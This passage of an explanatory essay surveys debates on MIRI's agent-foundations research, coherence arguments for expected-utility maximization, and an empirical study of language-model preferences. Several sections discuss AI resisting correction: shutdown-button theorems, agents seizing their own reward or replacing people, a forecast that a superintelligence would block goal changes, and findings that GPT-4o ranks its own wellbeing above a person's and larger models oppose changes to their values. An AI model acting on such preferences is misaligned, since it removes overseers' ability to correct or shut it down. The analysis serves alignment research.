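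One reply is that research on machine learning also makes people less confused. Another, from Rohin Shah, is that there are too many steps between better concepts and a safer machine. To explain his objection, Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build at least two further levels of theory or engineering on top of it, and imprecise if they can build one at most. Economics would be precise if people could reason from individual preferences, through markets, to inflation. Shah expects MIRI's theories to remain imprecise. Rice had used the same distinction in an earlier forum post, *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (2020), where Manheim commented that he disagreed with a key part of it.

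The precise specification argument is that HRAD would produce a theory exact enough for people to build an advanced AI from it and know how the system reasons inside. Of the four arguments, only this one requires someone to build an agent from the theory. It holds only if such a theory exists, is found before anyone builds superintelligence by other means, and is practical to use. Christiano suspects that good reasoning is inherently messy, which would rule the theory out. Daniel Dewey, a program officer at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought it plausible that HRAD's descriptions would be too demanding to apply to any practical system.

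Rice and Manheim have only modest evidence that people at MIRI made this argument. Demski wrote in 2020 that he expected people would eventually be able to build agents from the ground up, though he did not say he was working towards it. In 2006 Yudkowsky wrote that success in AI would take enough mastery of rationality to build a working rationalist "out of toothpicks and rubber bands", but he was writing about AI in general. His remarks in the 2013 strategy conversation are better evidence.

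The goal in the prediction argument is a theory that could roughly predict how any agent will act, including a neural network that nobody understands. Nobody has to build anything from this theory, but it will work only if all advanced AI systems, however people make them, have enough in common for one theory to cover them. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, says he is working towards such a theory. He compares it to statistical mechanics, without which physicists could predict little of interest, even though they could in principle calculate everything from quantum mechanics.

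Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made the prediction argument, although some critics seemed to attribute it to MIRI. Soares came fairly close in 2015, when he claimed MIRI's research would help people design safer systems of any architecture, but helping someone design a system requires less than predicting what an arbitrary system will do.

Precise specification resembles the design claim, except that the agent people build doesn't have to maximize expected utility. The prediction argument doesn't require the forecast claim, since a general theory of agents might cover many that have no consistent ranking of outcomes. All of the arguments except incidental utility also assume that research on machine learning safety isn't enough to align powerful AI, because if it is, HRAD is not the most important thing to do.

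### Building one agent and understanding all of them

Rice and Manheim express the difference between precise specification and prediction in logical notation. Let P(x) mean that people can understand and predict, to their satisfaction, how the AI system x will act. Precise specification requires that

∃x P(x)

which says that there is at least one such system. Prediction requires that

∀x P(x)

which says that every system is like this. The statement about every system is much stronger, so Rice and Manheim consider prediction the more ambitious goal.

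A comment under *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency*, a post about the same division, disputes this. It argues that writing a perfect chess program is a different task from summarizing how an arbitrary program plays, which someone could attempt without knowing the rules. This seems right, because a method for assessing any system people might build does not tell them how to build a good one, and someone who has worked out one ideal agent may know very little about other agents.

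The choice between these tasks affects which results count as progress. According to *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?*, designers want a single workable agent with the strongest possible properties, even if most agents lack them. People who want to describe existing agents need properties that all of them share, even if these are weak. Logical induction was a major step forward for designers, but bacteria and cats probably don't contain logical inductors. The post also reports a general impression that most people at MIRI, at least in the embedded agency group, were more interested in design.

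### What Wyeth and Manheim disagree about

Cole Wyeth, who works on AIXI, raised the question of MIRI's intentions in *Modeling versus Implementation* (2025). He builds abstract models of superintelligent agents and draws conclusions about safety from them. He considers AIXI, which has unlimited computing power, a roughly suitable model of an agent much smarter than anything it has to deal with. He doesn't need AIXI to be the true theory of agency, and he doubts any single theory would fit every context.

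Wyeth thought many other researchers in the field wanted to implement their theories one day. He named Demski, who he believed wanted to build a version of updateless decision theory, and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on infra-Bayesian physicalism. He traced this attitude to MIRI, which he understood to have "intended to build principled glass-box agents based on Bayesian decision theory". (People can inspect a glass-box agent's reasoning.) He did not mean this as a criticism and said he hoped those who were trying would succeed.

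Manheim replied that this was "not just misleading, but wrong". He wrote that highly reliable agent design was an eventual goal, as building rockets might be for someone taking high-school physics. By his account, MIRI's researchers knew that they did not know enough and were trying to find out what they were missing. They did not assume that glass-box agents or Bayesian decision theory would work. He said they gave up because deconfusion was very slow, everyone was wrong about the basics, and systems based on large language models were arriving too quickly. He added that only two of the routes in his paper with Rice involved building agents. By the paper's own definitions only one does, which slightly strengthens his point.

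Manheim is right that MIRI had no plan to implement a finished theory, as the agenda's discussion section makes clear. He also has a good answer to the phrase "based on Bayesian decision theory", because much of the research was about where that theory fails.

But Wyeth wrote about what MIRI intended, and a student who learns physics to build rockets does intend to build them. In 2013 Yudkowsky said that MIRI's mission was to build a Friendly AI, which is a firmer goal than Manheim's "eventual possible outcome". "Glass-box" also fairly describes the transparent designs MIRI's researchers preferred.

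Manheim also does not answer Wyeth's remarks about Demski and Kosoy. Those remarks are about what the two researchers wanted in 2025, so a correction about MIRI's past does not affect them. Wyeth's sentence would have been accurate if he had written that some of MIRI's leaders hoped to see, and perhaps build, a glass-box agent but did not yet know what theory it would use.

### From the code that runs to pure analogy

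Kosoy replied in the same thread that modelling and implementation are the ends of a spectrum. She described four degrees, starting from implementation:

1. Researchers prove theorems about the exact algorithm in their AI, and can use formal verification to check the code itself.
2. They prove or conjecture theorems about an algorithm that some civilization might have used, although it is impractical in this one, perhaps because other designs outperform it. The real code is conceptually very close, and there are good arguments that the differences do not affect safety.
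3. The ideal inspired the real algorithm, but heuristics do much of the work. Kosoy's example is Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation, and DQN, which uses a neural network to make the estimates. There is some reason to hope that the heuristics leave the safety properties intact.
4. The ideal is something like AIXI, completely infeasible and with little direct resemblance to the real algorithm. There is still some reason to believe that real AI will share some of its properties.

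Kosoy then said that one scale was not enough and suggested three measures of how far to trust a formal result. The first is how close the object in the theorem is to the code that runs, judged by the strength of the arguments for the analogy. The second is how much evidence supports the formal statement, from a proof on widely accepted foundations down to a conjecture that researchers have tried hard to refute. The third is how well justified the model's assumptions are. At the very least, she wrote, researchers must make sure they are not assuming away the core of the problem.

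Two results on topics from the agenda, logical induction and the theorem about the shutdown button, show why the measures need to be separate. Logical induction comes with proofs, so the evidence for the formal statement is about as strong as it can be. It rests on modest assumptions, that a theorem-prover keeps working and that the traders' strategies run reasonably fast. But its guarantees are about the long run, so they leave out much of what makes reasoning under time pressure difficult. The algorithm is also impractical, so applying the result to a trained network would fall at the AIXI end of Kosoy's spectrum, unless somebody builds a practical system that borrows from the market design.

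The shutdown theorem is about the agent whose corrected utility leads it to neglect its shutdown mechanism. It also has a proof, and the agent is just as far from any real code. The theorem's weak point is the assumption that the agent maximizes expected utility.

The shutdown theorem is useful even if it is far from code, because it shows that a proposed correction fails, whereas logical induction guarantees that a kind of reasoner succeeds. Wyeth says he is fairly comfortable using abstract models to predict why alignment plans won't work, but that concluding a plan will work requires knowing that the model holds up under vast increases in intelligence. Someone who proposed the same correction for a real planning system would have to explain why it should work there after failing in a much simpler case. They might have an answer, but it would rely on something other than the correction,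 such as the system maintaining its equipment out of habit.

Kosoy's list of uses for the modelling end of the spectrum includes demonstrating threats, checking whether a theory is heading in the right direction, and having a backup plan that is better than nothing. For safety, though, she wants to be as close to implementation as possible, which fits Wyeth's description of her. She suggested ways to include parts that nobody can prove safe. For instance, a heuristic could attach a formal certificate of validity to each suggestion, or designers could prove that whatever the heuristic does, the whole system will do no worse than if it had done nothing. One reply agreed with her about the spectrum but thought it unrealistic to expect better than the two degrees nearest to modelling, which Kosoy jokingly took as a challenge.

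### A standard for decisions and a procedure for making them

A standard for decisions is a criterion for judging which choices are good, while a procedure is the series of steps an agent follows to choose. Thoma's point that expected utility could be a sound standard but a bad procedure applies to machines as well as people. The standard and the procedure can even conflict.

Suppose a programmer accepts causal decision theory as a standard, so that the right act is the one that would cause the best results. The programmer must write a program, two copies of which will play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. If the program follows causal decision theory, both copies defect and get 1 each, whereas they get 2 each if it cooperates with its copy. The choice of code causes both moves, so by the causal standard the programmer should write the program that cooperates, even though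 that program will violate the standard when it plays.

Researchers can study a standard without designing an agent that calculates it. Bensinger said in his forum comments that people around MIRI cared mainly about the standard. "Functional" in functional decision theory refers to which outputs an agent gives for which inputs, however it computes them.

*Unbounded Analysis*, an unfinished article about programs that would need impossibly large computers, gives a reason why MIRI's papers contain so many algorithms. Trying to write code for an unlimited computer is a way to find gaps in a definition. The article describes someone who uses a symbol in formulas for the "ideal goodness" of a chess move, then gets stuck programming the part that determines goodness and discovers that they never knew what the symbol meant. A paper can therefore include an algorithm to test a definition, with no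 plan to run it. The logical induction algorithm had roughly this role, since it proved that a reasoner could meet the criterion.

A standard can also apply to systems that nobody understands. One participant in Wyeth's thread pointed out that researchers could in principle prove things about a black box if it satisfied certain requirements. This fits modern AI much better than a plan to write every component by hand, but somebody still has to find out whether the box satisfies those requirements. Testing alone could never show whether a system meets the logical induction criterion, because the criterion concerns long-run behavior, and any finite record of the system's probabilities is compatible with both meeting it and failing it.

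### If real systems never come close

Dewey pointed out that AIXI and Solomonoff's ideal predictor are particularly strong examples of work close to HRAD, yet neither seems to have been applicable to real AI systems. If real systems do not approach the ideal, what researchers learn about it may not apply to them.

Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI, gave a partial answer in a paper published the same year as the agenda. *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) accepts that models like AIXI might never lead to useful designs, but argues that they could still reveal safety problems. It compares this to computer security, where Butler Lampson used theoretical models in 1973 to identify what he called the confinement problem, which researchers later worked on.

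Their main example is an agent that takes control of its own reward. In experiments in the 1950s, rats that could stimulate their brains' reward circuitry with a lever kept pressing it, even instead of eating. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that several kinds of AIXI-like agent would similarly take control of their inputs. Dewey showed that such an agent would try to replace people with a more reliable mechanism if it depended on those people for rewards. Muehlhauser and Hibbard stress that these results do not require infinite computation, because they also hold for finite versions of AIXI.

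Hibbard also found that an agent avoids the problem if it has some foreknowledge of its environment and, instead of a reward signal, a utility function that it applies to its own model of the environment.

The warning therefore applies to a real system that shares the features the proof relies on, even if it differs from AIXI in other ways. The important feature here is choosing actions for the reward they will bring. Wyeth notes that this differs from standard reinforcement learning, in which engineers use a reward signal to train a system that later carries out the behavior it has learned. If training happens to produce a system that plans to get reward, the warning applies even if the system has modest computing power, but the theorem doesn't cover other systems, however powerful they are.

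*Unbounded Analysis* defends this research more generally by arguing that people who can't solve a problem with infinite computing power definitely can't solve it with a limited amount. This is true if "solving" means being able to state what a program has to do, but not if it means getting a machine to do the job, as Soares's point about evolution suggests. So the argument supports research on ideal agents as a way to understand a task, but it does not show that builders need that understanding first.

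The article also describes how such research can go wrong. One mistake is to assume that an agent can simulate its successor exactly. This makes the successor easy to trust, but only because the model has removed the difficulty, and the agent would have to be larger than anything it built. Another mistake is to add a term for "all effects of the agent's actions on its own hardware" to the formula without saying how to calculate it. According to the article, one warning sign in both cases is that the paper is too easy to write.

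Even a model that passes these checks may be misleading. The article challenges anyone who thinks the Löbian obstacle is an artifact of logic to show how probabilistic reasoning resolves it, and Demski and his colleagues have since partly done so. The objection that the obstacle is an artifact is partly right, since some of the trouble came from the model. Yudkowsky had written in 2016 that only the simpler properties of a solution would carry over to real AI.

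Before the exchange with Manheim, Wyeth had suggested tests for whether an ideal is useful, in *What Makes a Theory of Intelligence Useful?*. A good theory should not depend much on arbitrary choices in its definitions, and an agent should be able to learn whatever the theory leaves unspecified. The theory should also have a smooth version that gradient methods can optimize, because almost all practical machine learning works that way. Wyeth thinks Solomonoff's predictor does well on these tests and AIXI somewhat less well. He argues that transformers, the networks behind language models, succeed because their training is a smooth approximation to the problem Solomonoff's predictor solves. He can't see what a smooth version of logical induction would look like, and doubts that logical induction is an essential step towards understanding real systems.

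Wyeth is fairly convinced that functional decision theory is correct where it applies, but he thinks it outperforms causal decision theory only in a very narrow range of problems unless agents are simple, exact programs that can be copied perfectly. He accepts that basic research and deconfusion will often look far from any application, but as a rough timetable he suggests that decision theory from five years ago should typically be turning into machine learning conference papers today.

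## Must a capable AI resemble a utility maximizer?

How far the theorems about shutdown buttons apply to real machines depends on the forecast that advanced AI will behave roughly like an expected-utility maximizer, whoever builds it. The main argument for this forecast is that agents waste resources if they don't behave like maximizers.

### Paying to go in a circle

Suppose an agent owns A and prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. It will pay $1 to swap A for B, another $1 to swap B for C, and another $1 to swap C for A. It then has A again but is $3 poorer, and it would accept the same offers again. Philosophers call such an agent a money pump. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the example of an academic with cyclic preferences among three job contracts, who pays the dean $20 for each exchange and ends up with the first contract again after paying $60.

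No utility function fits these preferences, because B's number would have to be higher than A's, C's higher than B's, and A's higher than C's. Coherence arguments generalize from such cases. They are meant to show that an agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy whenever no utility function fits its choices. A dominated strategy leaves the agent worse off in some way it cares about and better off in none.

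Yudkowsky made the case at length in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In one example, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so however she values oranges, she would have done better not to trade.

Another example is a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If he pays $1,000,000 for a transplant that saves one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could save more lives by moving the money. If no such reallocation would save more lives, an observer can find a price per life consistent with his choices, apart from complications with options too large for the budget. The administrator doesn't need to have a price in mind, and might be horrified by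 the idea.

Yudkowsky's conclusion about AI is also about how its behavior looks from the outside. If people cannot see a sufficiently advanced AI going in circles, he expects that by default it will look to them, at least approximately, as if it had probabilities and a utility function and maximized expected utility. He accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but he thinks people probably won't be able to spot such mistakes in a machine much smarter than they are. He also says that his examples are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not proofs by a mathematician's standards.

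### Any behavior maximizes something

In 2018 Rohin Shah argued that this conclusion predicts nothing, even if it is true. Take any agent at all. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the agent's next action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The agent scores 1 at every step and any other behavior would score less, so the agent maximizes U. Others had used this construction before. A co-author of one earlier paper added that the agent must score 0 forever after it first departs from the expected behavior, because otherwise it might depart once to collect more points later.

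One of Shah's examples is a robot that twitches constantly because its motors are connected to a random number generator. Its behavior maximizes a function like U, and nobody can exploit it, but it isn't trying to achieve anything. A commenter worried that the robot might seize resources to keep twitching. Shah agreed that a superintelligent agent trying to maximize its twitching would be a threat, but said this robot isn't trying to maximize anything.

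People worry that maximizers will gather resources and protect their goals. Shah argues that this worry assumes the AI has goals about the world, which coherence alone does not imply. The fear that a slightly wrong utility function would lead to catastrophe rests on the same assumption. For example, if someone changes U so that it also assigns the maximum value to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe, the worst that can happen is that he stubs his toe.

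Shah thought people probably would build goal-directed AI, but for reasons unrelated to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. He wanted those reasons stated because the argument depends on them.

In a comment on Shah's post, Yudkowsky replied that Shah had missed how the argument works in practice. When a training process grades an AI by later outcomes, strategies that lead back to where they started score worse. Natural selection does something similar, which is why animals mostly behave as if they had ranked their desires. An AI could in theory have an elaborate preference for one exact history, but Yudkowsky did not think that possibility helped much in predicting what training produces.

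Another participant replied that this answer combines two arguments. One is that AI systems will care about outcomes, because developers will train them to get results. The other is that an agent that cares about outcomes and is good at achieving them will act like a maximizer. Only the second is a coherence argument, and most of the disagreement about AI is over the first. The participant gave the example of high-school students running a pretend stock market. They don't care how much play money they end up with, but they love making prices show their favorite funny numbers, so their market would be full of easy profits that nobody takes.

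Someone objected that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the trading to classmates who wanted to keep theirs. That is true if there are such classmates. Competition favors coherent traders only when some traders want what the competition rewards, so the first argument is still needed.

### Avoiding the losses without a utility function

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed an earlier step in the argument in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Writers on AI safety often cite theorems that supposedly prove that agents must maximize expected utility or risk following dominated strategies. Thornley examined these theorems and found that none of them proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, does not mention dominated strategies. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky took to be the real argument, does concern them, but it assumes that the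 agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley concentrates on completeness, the axiom that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. An agent that prefers neither might have what he calls a preferential gap rather than being indifferent. The test is to improve one option slightly. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar, but someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. No utility function fits that pattern, because it would have to assign the egg and the album equal utility, and the extra dollar would then make the egg the preferred option.

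A gap seems to allow a money pump. Suppose the agent has the egg and a dollar, and someone offers to trade the album for both. The agent has no preference, so it might accept. For the same reason, it might then accept an offer to trade the album for the egg alone. It would then have lost a dollar for nothing, even if it had known about both offers in advance.

Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. An agent that follows this rule can trade the egg and the dollar for the album, but it will not then trade the album for the egg alone, because it likes that less than the egg and the dollar it turned down. Keeping the album does not go against its preferences, since it never preferred the egg to the album.

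Thornley also shows that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down X to reach a choice between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y, because the agent likes Y less than X, so it must take Z. This would go against its preferences only if it liked Z less than Y. But then, by transitivity, it would also like Z less than X. An agent that foresaw this would have taken X, because it likes both Y and Z less.

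Real agents often don't know what offers are coming. If an agent unexpectedly had to choose between two options that were both worse than something it had turned down, it would have to break the rule. Thornley would blame that loss on the agent's ignorance, not its preferences. This seems fair, because the money pumps are also supposed to work on agents that know what is coming.

Shah replied with a short theorem of his own. If an agent can state, for any two possible worlds, how much it would pay to move from one to the other, and nobody can money-pump it, then its preferences cannot be circular. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that ruling out circular preferences is not enough to give an agent a utility function. Shah agreed about the mathematics but thought that people had already noticed the problem with completeness, and that an English summary of a theorem can't be expected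 to list every assumption.

Completeness matters for the shutdown problem, where the agent had a reason to disable the button because it preferred running to shutting down. An agent with a preferential gap between the two would not have that reason, and making one option slightly better would not give it one. It might still disable the button arbitrarily, so a gap alone would not make it safe. But the theorems about maximizers would not apply to it, and no money pump would force it to become a maximizer.

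Yudkowsky's money pump for the independence axiom has a similar weakness. It uses a version of the Allais paradox, in which most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Suppose a coin toss decides whether such a person gets a prize, and a switch determines whether that prize is the certain $1 million or the 90% chance of $5 million. The switch starts on the certain million. Before the toss, the person is choosing between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, so they pay a penny to move the switch to the gamble. If they win the toss, they prefer the certain million and pay another penny to move the switch back.

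In December 2022, a LessWrong commenter objected to the step where the person sees the coin and changes their mind. The commenter argued that an agent that is stable when it reflects on itself will be updateless, like the agents that pay Omega. Such an agent would choose a plan for the whole game before the toss and stick to it, so it would pay one penny, leave the switch on the gamble and get what it wanted. The commenter concluded that utility theory was a mistake, and that the community that had discovered updatelessness had failed to notice. That goes too far, since Wei Dai's formula for updateless choice itself maximizes expected utility, but an updateless agent doesn't need a utility function to avoid this trap.

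These pumps work on agents that act on each preference as it comes up and ignore what they did or planned earlier. An agent that remembers what it has turned down, or keeps to its plans, can escape some of these pumps even if its preferences don't fit the formula.

### Pressure towards coherence

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepted Shah's logic but thought he had answered the wrong question. She argued that coherence can matter by making some kinds of behavior more likely, even if it rules none out. She also argued that an agent can look coherent from the outside and still be in conflict with itself. She compared two parked cars, one with a couple who are happy where they are and one with a couple who can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars are behaving identically, but the second will probably drive off once the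 argument is over.

Grace's more realistic example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It accepts a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, then agrees to limit the membership to evenings in exchange for $1 off. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the classes. An observer could invent a utility function that fits these choices, perhaps one for a program that likes agreeing to things. But if the program wants its user to have money and a good membership, and weighs these differently each time, it has a reason to become more consistent. Its makers have a similar reason to change it, and a more consistent rival might do better.

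Grace expects an agent that changes for such reasons to become a less conflicted version of itself. If it sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen, it will probably settle on a figure like twelve. It is much less likely to develop an unrelated desire, such as to ride a dolphin. With fewer conflicts, it will waste less effort working against itself and pursue its goals more forcefully, which she thinks makes AI at least slightly more dangerous.

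She does not claim to know how strong the pressure is. It can't be overwhelming, because humans still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years. She also accepts that the pressure may not affect a system that has nothing like preferences.

After some discussion, Shah and Grace found that they mostly agreed. Shah accepted that an agent with weak or conflicting goals might come under pressure to pursue them more consistently. But he doubted that being intelligent implies having any goals at all, and he questioned whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cared about anything.

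Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, complained instead that nobody had explained what it would mean for a real-world agent to be a coherent maximizer. If people define its utility function by its behavior, Shah's objection applies. Grace relied on preferences inside the agent, but when she had to say what they were, she mostly described the behavior they tend to produce. Ngo said he didn't know what her claim meant, not that it was false.

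Ngo compared utility to the health points of video game characters. Someone could prove theorems about health points, such as that more are always better. Real people also die if they take too much damage, but that does not mean they have health points. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecasting researcher, replied that a theorem showing that doctors should treat patients as if they had health points could be a huge advance in deciding whom to treat first. Ngo agreed that it might help with that, much as utilities help in economics. But he would not want anyone to design an artificial liver by trying to maximize its health points, because the concept has nothing to do with cells or tissues. He concluded that utility functions are a bad abstraction for reasoning about AGI, and that people who use them to think about its design make the same mistake as the liver designer.

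This criticism weakens the design claim more than the forecast claim. Predicting that an AI will hold on to useful resources may not require knowing how its goals work internally, but predicting what a particular system will do in a new situation, or changing its goals, probably does.

### A mess that sorts itself out

The comment about updatelessness answered a LessWrong question about why people at MIRI, such as Bensinger, still treated expected-utility maximizers as the standard example of dangerous AI. The questioner was worried about AI, but thought the danger came from systems that pursue goals and compete for power, whether or not a utility function describes them. The questioner knew of no training method that selects for maximizers, and also cited a model by John Wentworth in which an agent made of several subagents cannot be exploited, even though no single utility function describes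 it.

Several respondents defended the maximizer as a tool for thinking. One said the main reason for the emphasis on maximizers was that researchers had no good mathematics for goal-directed systems that fall short of maximizing. The economist Robert Aumann had worked out utility theory without the completeness axiom, but in his version an agent's utility function is no longer unique. Another respondent pointed out that a maximizer may be close to stable when it reflects on and changes itself. If researchers want to know what an AI will do after it has rewritten its own code, it helps to start with one whose goals stay the same.

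Another answer came closer to the forecast claim. Its author thought a language model trained to imitate people could perhaps match the best humans at every task, but did not expect imitation to go much further. In the author's view, a system far better than people would have to choose actions for their consequences, and utility maximization captures the core of that. Developers have since put more effort into training language models on whether their work succeeds, which on this view makes the old arguments more relevant.

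Soares said in 2023 that he expected the first powerful AI minds, by default, to be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no separate part that held their goal. He was clarifying his frequent claim that most of the alignment problem was about pointing a powerful mind at anything at all. He denied meaning, as some readers had thought, that any practical AI would be cleanly organized around one objective and that the hard part was putting the right objective in the "goal slot". He thought that giving an AI even a rough goal slot, and keeping it stable as the AI reflected on itself, would take a mastery of cognition that people were unlikely to achieve by accident.

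But Soares thought that by the time an AI was fully superintelligent, it would at least behave as if it were oriented around a particular goal, and he guessed that its internal structure would eventually become tidy too. By then, he thought, it would not let anyone change the goal. Even earlier, if an AI could force the future into a narrow range of outcomes, he thought it would usually be reasonable to describe it as pursuing some objective.

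In his post, Soares also says the diamond machine problem was partly meant to draw attention to how hard it is to build a mind around something like a goal slot. People kept answering with training methods that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some situations, which he thought missed the point. So he did not think AI systems would start out as tidy maximizers. He thought building one deliberately would take great skill, and that otherwise a messy AI might turn itself into one with a goal nobody had chosen.

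A commenter asked why an AI's goals would become clearer as it became more capable, since humans stay uncertain about theirs. A respondent gave the example of an AI that wants to make water and then learns that hydrogen comes in a light form and a heavy form. The AI might waste its resources turning one kind of water into the other and back again, decide that only heavy water counts, or put 90% of its resources into heavy water and 10% into light. The respondent took Soares to be predicting only that capable agents would stop going back and forth. If one part of the AI controlled it on Mondays and Tuesdays and another part on the other days, each part would have a reason to disable the other or agree on a compromise.

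That prediction is fairly modest. An AI that divides its effort 90 to 10 because it is unsure what it should want would satisfy it. The AI could also care about how it gets results. In another LessWrong discussion, the commenter faul_sname noted that many people won't lie even when they are confident that lying would help them and nobody would find out. The commenter expected AI systems to have similar scruples, because scruples would make others more willing to cooperate with them. Jeremy Gillen, who defended the coherence arguments there, replied that the arguments assume goals about the future and start to fail when an agent cares more about its immediate actions. He accepted that some of the results about agents that resist correction might not apply to agents with such preferences. But he doubted that people would have enough control over an AI's preferences, or that the preferences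 would last as the AI learned more about the world.

### What language models say they prefer

Most of this debate took place with hardly any measurements. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested whether a utility function could describe the preferences of large language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 models, 18 of them open-source, and asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

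The researchers asked each question several times and swapped the order of the options, since a model might tend to pick whichever came first. This gave them a probability that the model would choose x over y. They then looked for utilities that would predict these probabilities. In their method, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers, and

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

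where Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If x has an average utility of 1 and y has 0.5, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 69% of the time. The better one set of utilities predicts all the choices, the more coherent the preferences are.

Larger models fitted this description better. They were also more decisive, and their preferences formed cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A) less often. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. Choosing at random between each pair would give 25%, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. A low figure is therefore evidence that a model's preferences are ordered, but the order need not come from goals, because a program that always picked the alphabetically first option would never form a cycle either.

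Some of the other tests were harder to pass in that way. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and compared the utility of each lottery with the average utility of its prizes. The two were closer in larger models. This also held when the question did not mention probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the average for the individual candidates, weighted by their chances.

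The researchers also looked for signs that models value some situations as steps towards others. They wrote 20 scenarios in which each of two starting points could lead to either of two endings. One starting point might have a 70% chance of a good ending and the other only 20%. The larger the model, the more closely its utilities for the starting points tended to match the expected utility of their endings. The match disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. Valuing situations as steps towards others is closer to what Shah meant by goal-directed behavior than a lack of circular preferences is.

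These preferences are more loosely linked to what models do. In one test, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with the highest measured utility a little over 60% of the time, and the test measured only what they said they would do.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that a simple formula could estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, and that the estimates were more accurate in larger models. This partly answers Ngo's question about what inside an agent could count as its preferences. But information can be present in a network without controlling its choices, so the result does not show that the models calculate utilities to decide.

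The method doesn't capture Thornley's distinction between indifference and a preferential gap. A model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't reply that it has no preference. If it splits its answers evenly, the fitted utilities can treat that as noise whether the model is indifferent or has a preferential gap. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the answers changed. Larger models are more decisive, which suggests that they have fewer preferential gaps but can't show that they have none.

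Some of the preferences were disturbing. By comparing different numbers of lives, the researchers estimated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Yudkowsky's hospital administrator might have unstated exchange rates of this kind. But when asked directly, GPT-4o may deny valuing people from one country above another, so its answers depend on the kind of question. This is a problem for the view that one coherent set of values guides everything the model does.

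Another finding is evidence against consistent maximization. When the researchers offered models $1,000 now or a different sum later, the answers of larger models increasingly fitted a hyperbolic curve, as people's do. On such a curve, the value of money falls steeply over the first few months of delay and more slowly after that. For example, an agent might divide each sum by one plus the number of months it has to wait. It would prefer $1,000 now to $1,500 in a month, because it values the later sum at only $750. But it would prefer $1,500 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, because it values these at about $107 and $77. After a year, the same rule would make it switch to the $1,000, so someone could charge it once for choosing the $1,500 and again for switching. The tests did not follow any model over time, so they don't show that a model would change its mind in this way.

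The researchers also tested corrigibility by asking models to evaluate futures in which their own preferences had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of preferences they held strongly. Soares and Fallenstein would have expected this of a maximizer, but Mazeika and colleagues note that this result does not show that current models actively resist attempts to change their values. A model's opinion about a hypothetical change is also weak evidence of what it would do if it could prevent a real one while working as an agent on a long task.

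## Did deep learning make the agenda's picture of AI obsolete?

Whatever order Mazeika and colleagues found in language models' preferences came from training. Nobody had written a utility function for the models. Critics who call the agenda outdated often have this in mind, but they make several different complaints. Some say MIRI expected another kind of AI to succeed. Others say it assumed that developers could choose an AI's goal and write it in, or that its results do not apply to trained networks. Even if MIRI's forecast about neural networks was wrong, its theorems might still apply to them, so the complaints need separate answers.

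### The bet against neural networks

Bensinger's *Some abstract, non-technical reasons to be non-maximally-pessimistic about AI alignment* (2021) was mostly a list he had written for friends in 2018. One of his reasons for hope was that people had not tried very hard to find approaches unlike MIRI's. A commenter asked whether he had never heard of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what someone wants from how they behave, or of other safety research on deep learning. The commenter argued that MIRI had bet heavily against deep learning "and lost on that bet just as heavily", but added that MIRI's work might still have been a good investment for the world.

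Bensinger had meant that very few people had worked on alignment at all, given how important it was, and he had not mentioned deep learning. But he agreed that the remark about the bet was "straightforwardly true in two different ways". First, before deep learning took off, Yudkowsky had not predicted that neural networks would be a big deal. He expected some other approach to reach milestones such as mastering Go, neither neural networks nor the older AI that follows hand-written rules about symbols. Second, MIRI thought that nobody could align systems built with current deep learning, so it had bet on finding kinds of AI that people could align. Its researchers thought this would probably fail but was worth trying.

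Bensinger thought the most relevant bet would have been that deep learning would be too opaque to align, and he did not think MIRI had lost that one. He said MIRI was as pessimistic about deep networks as ever. He asked the critic how the world could reach a very good outcome if developers built the first AGI with 2021 methods.

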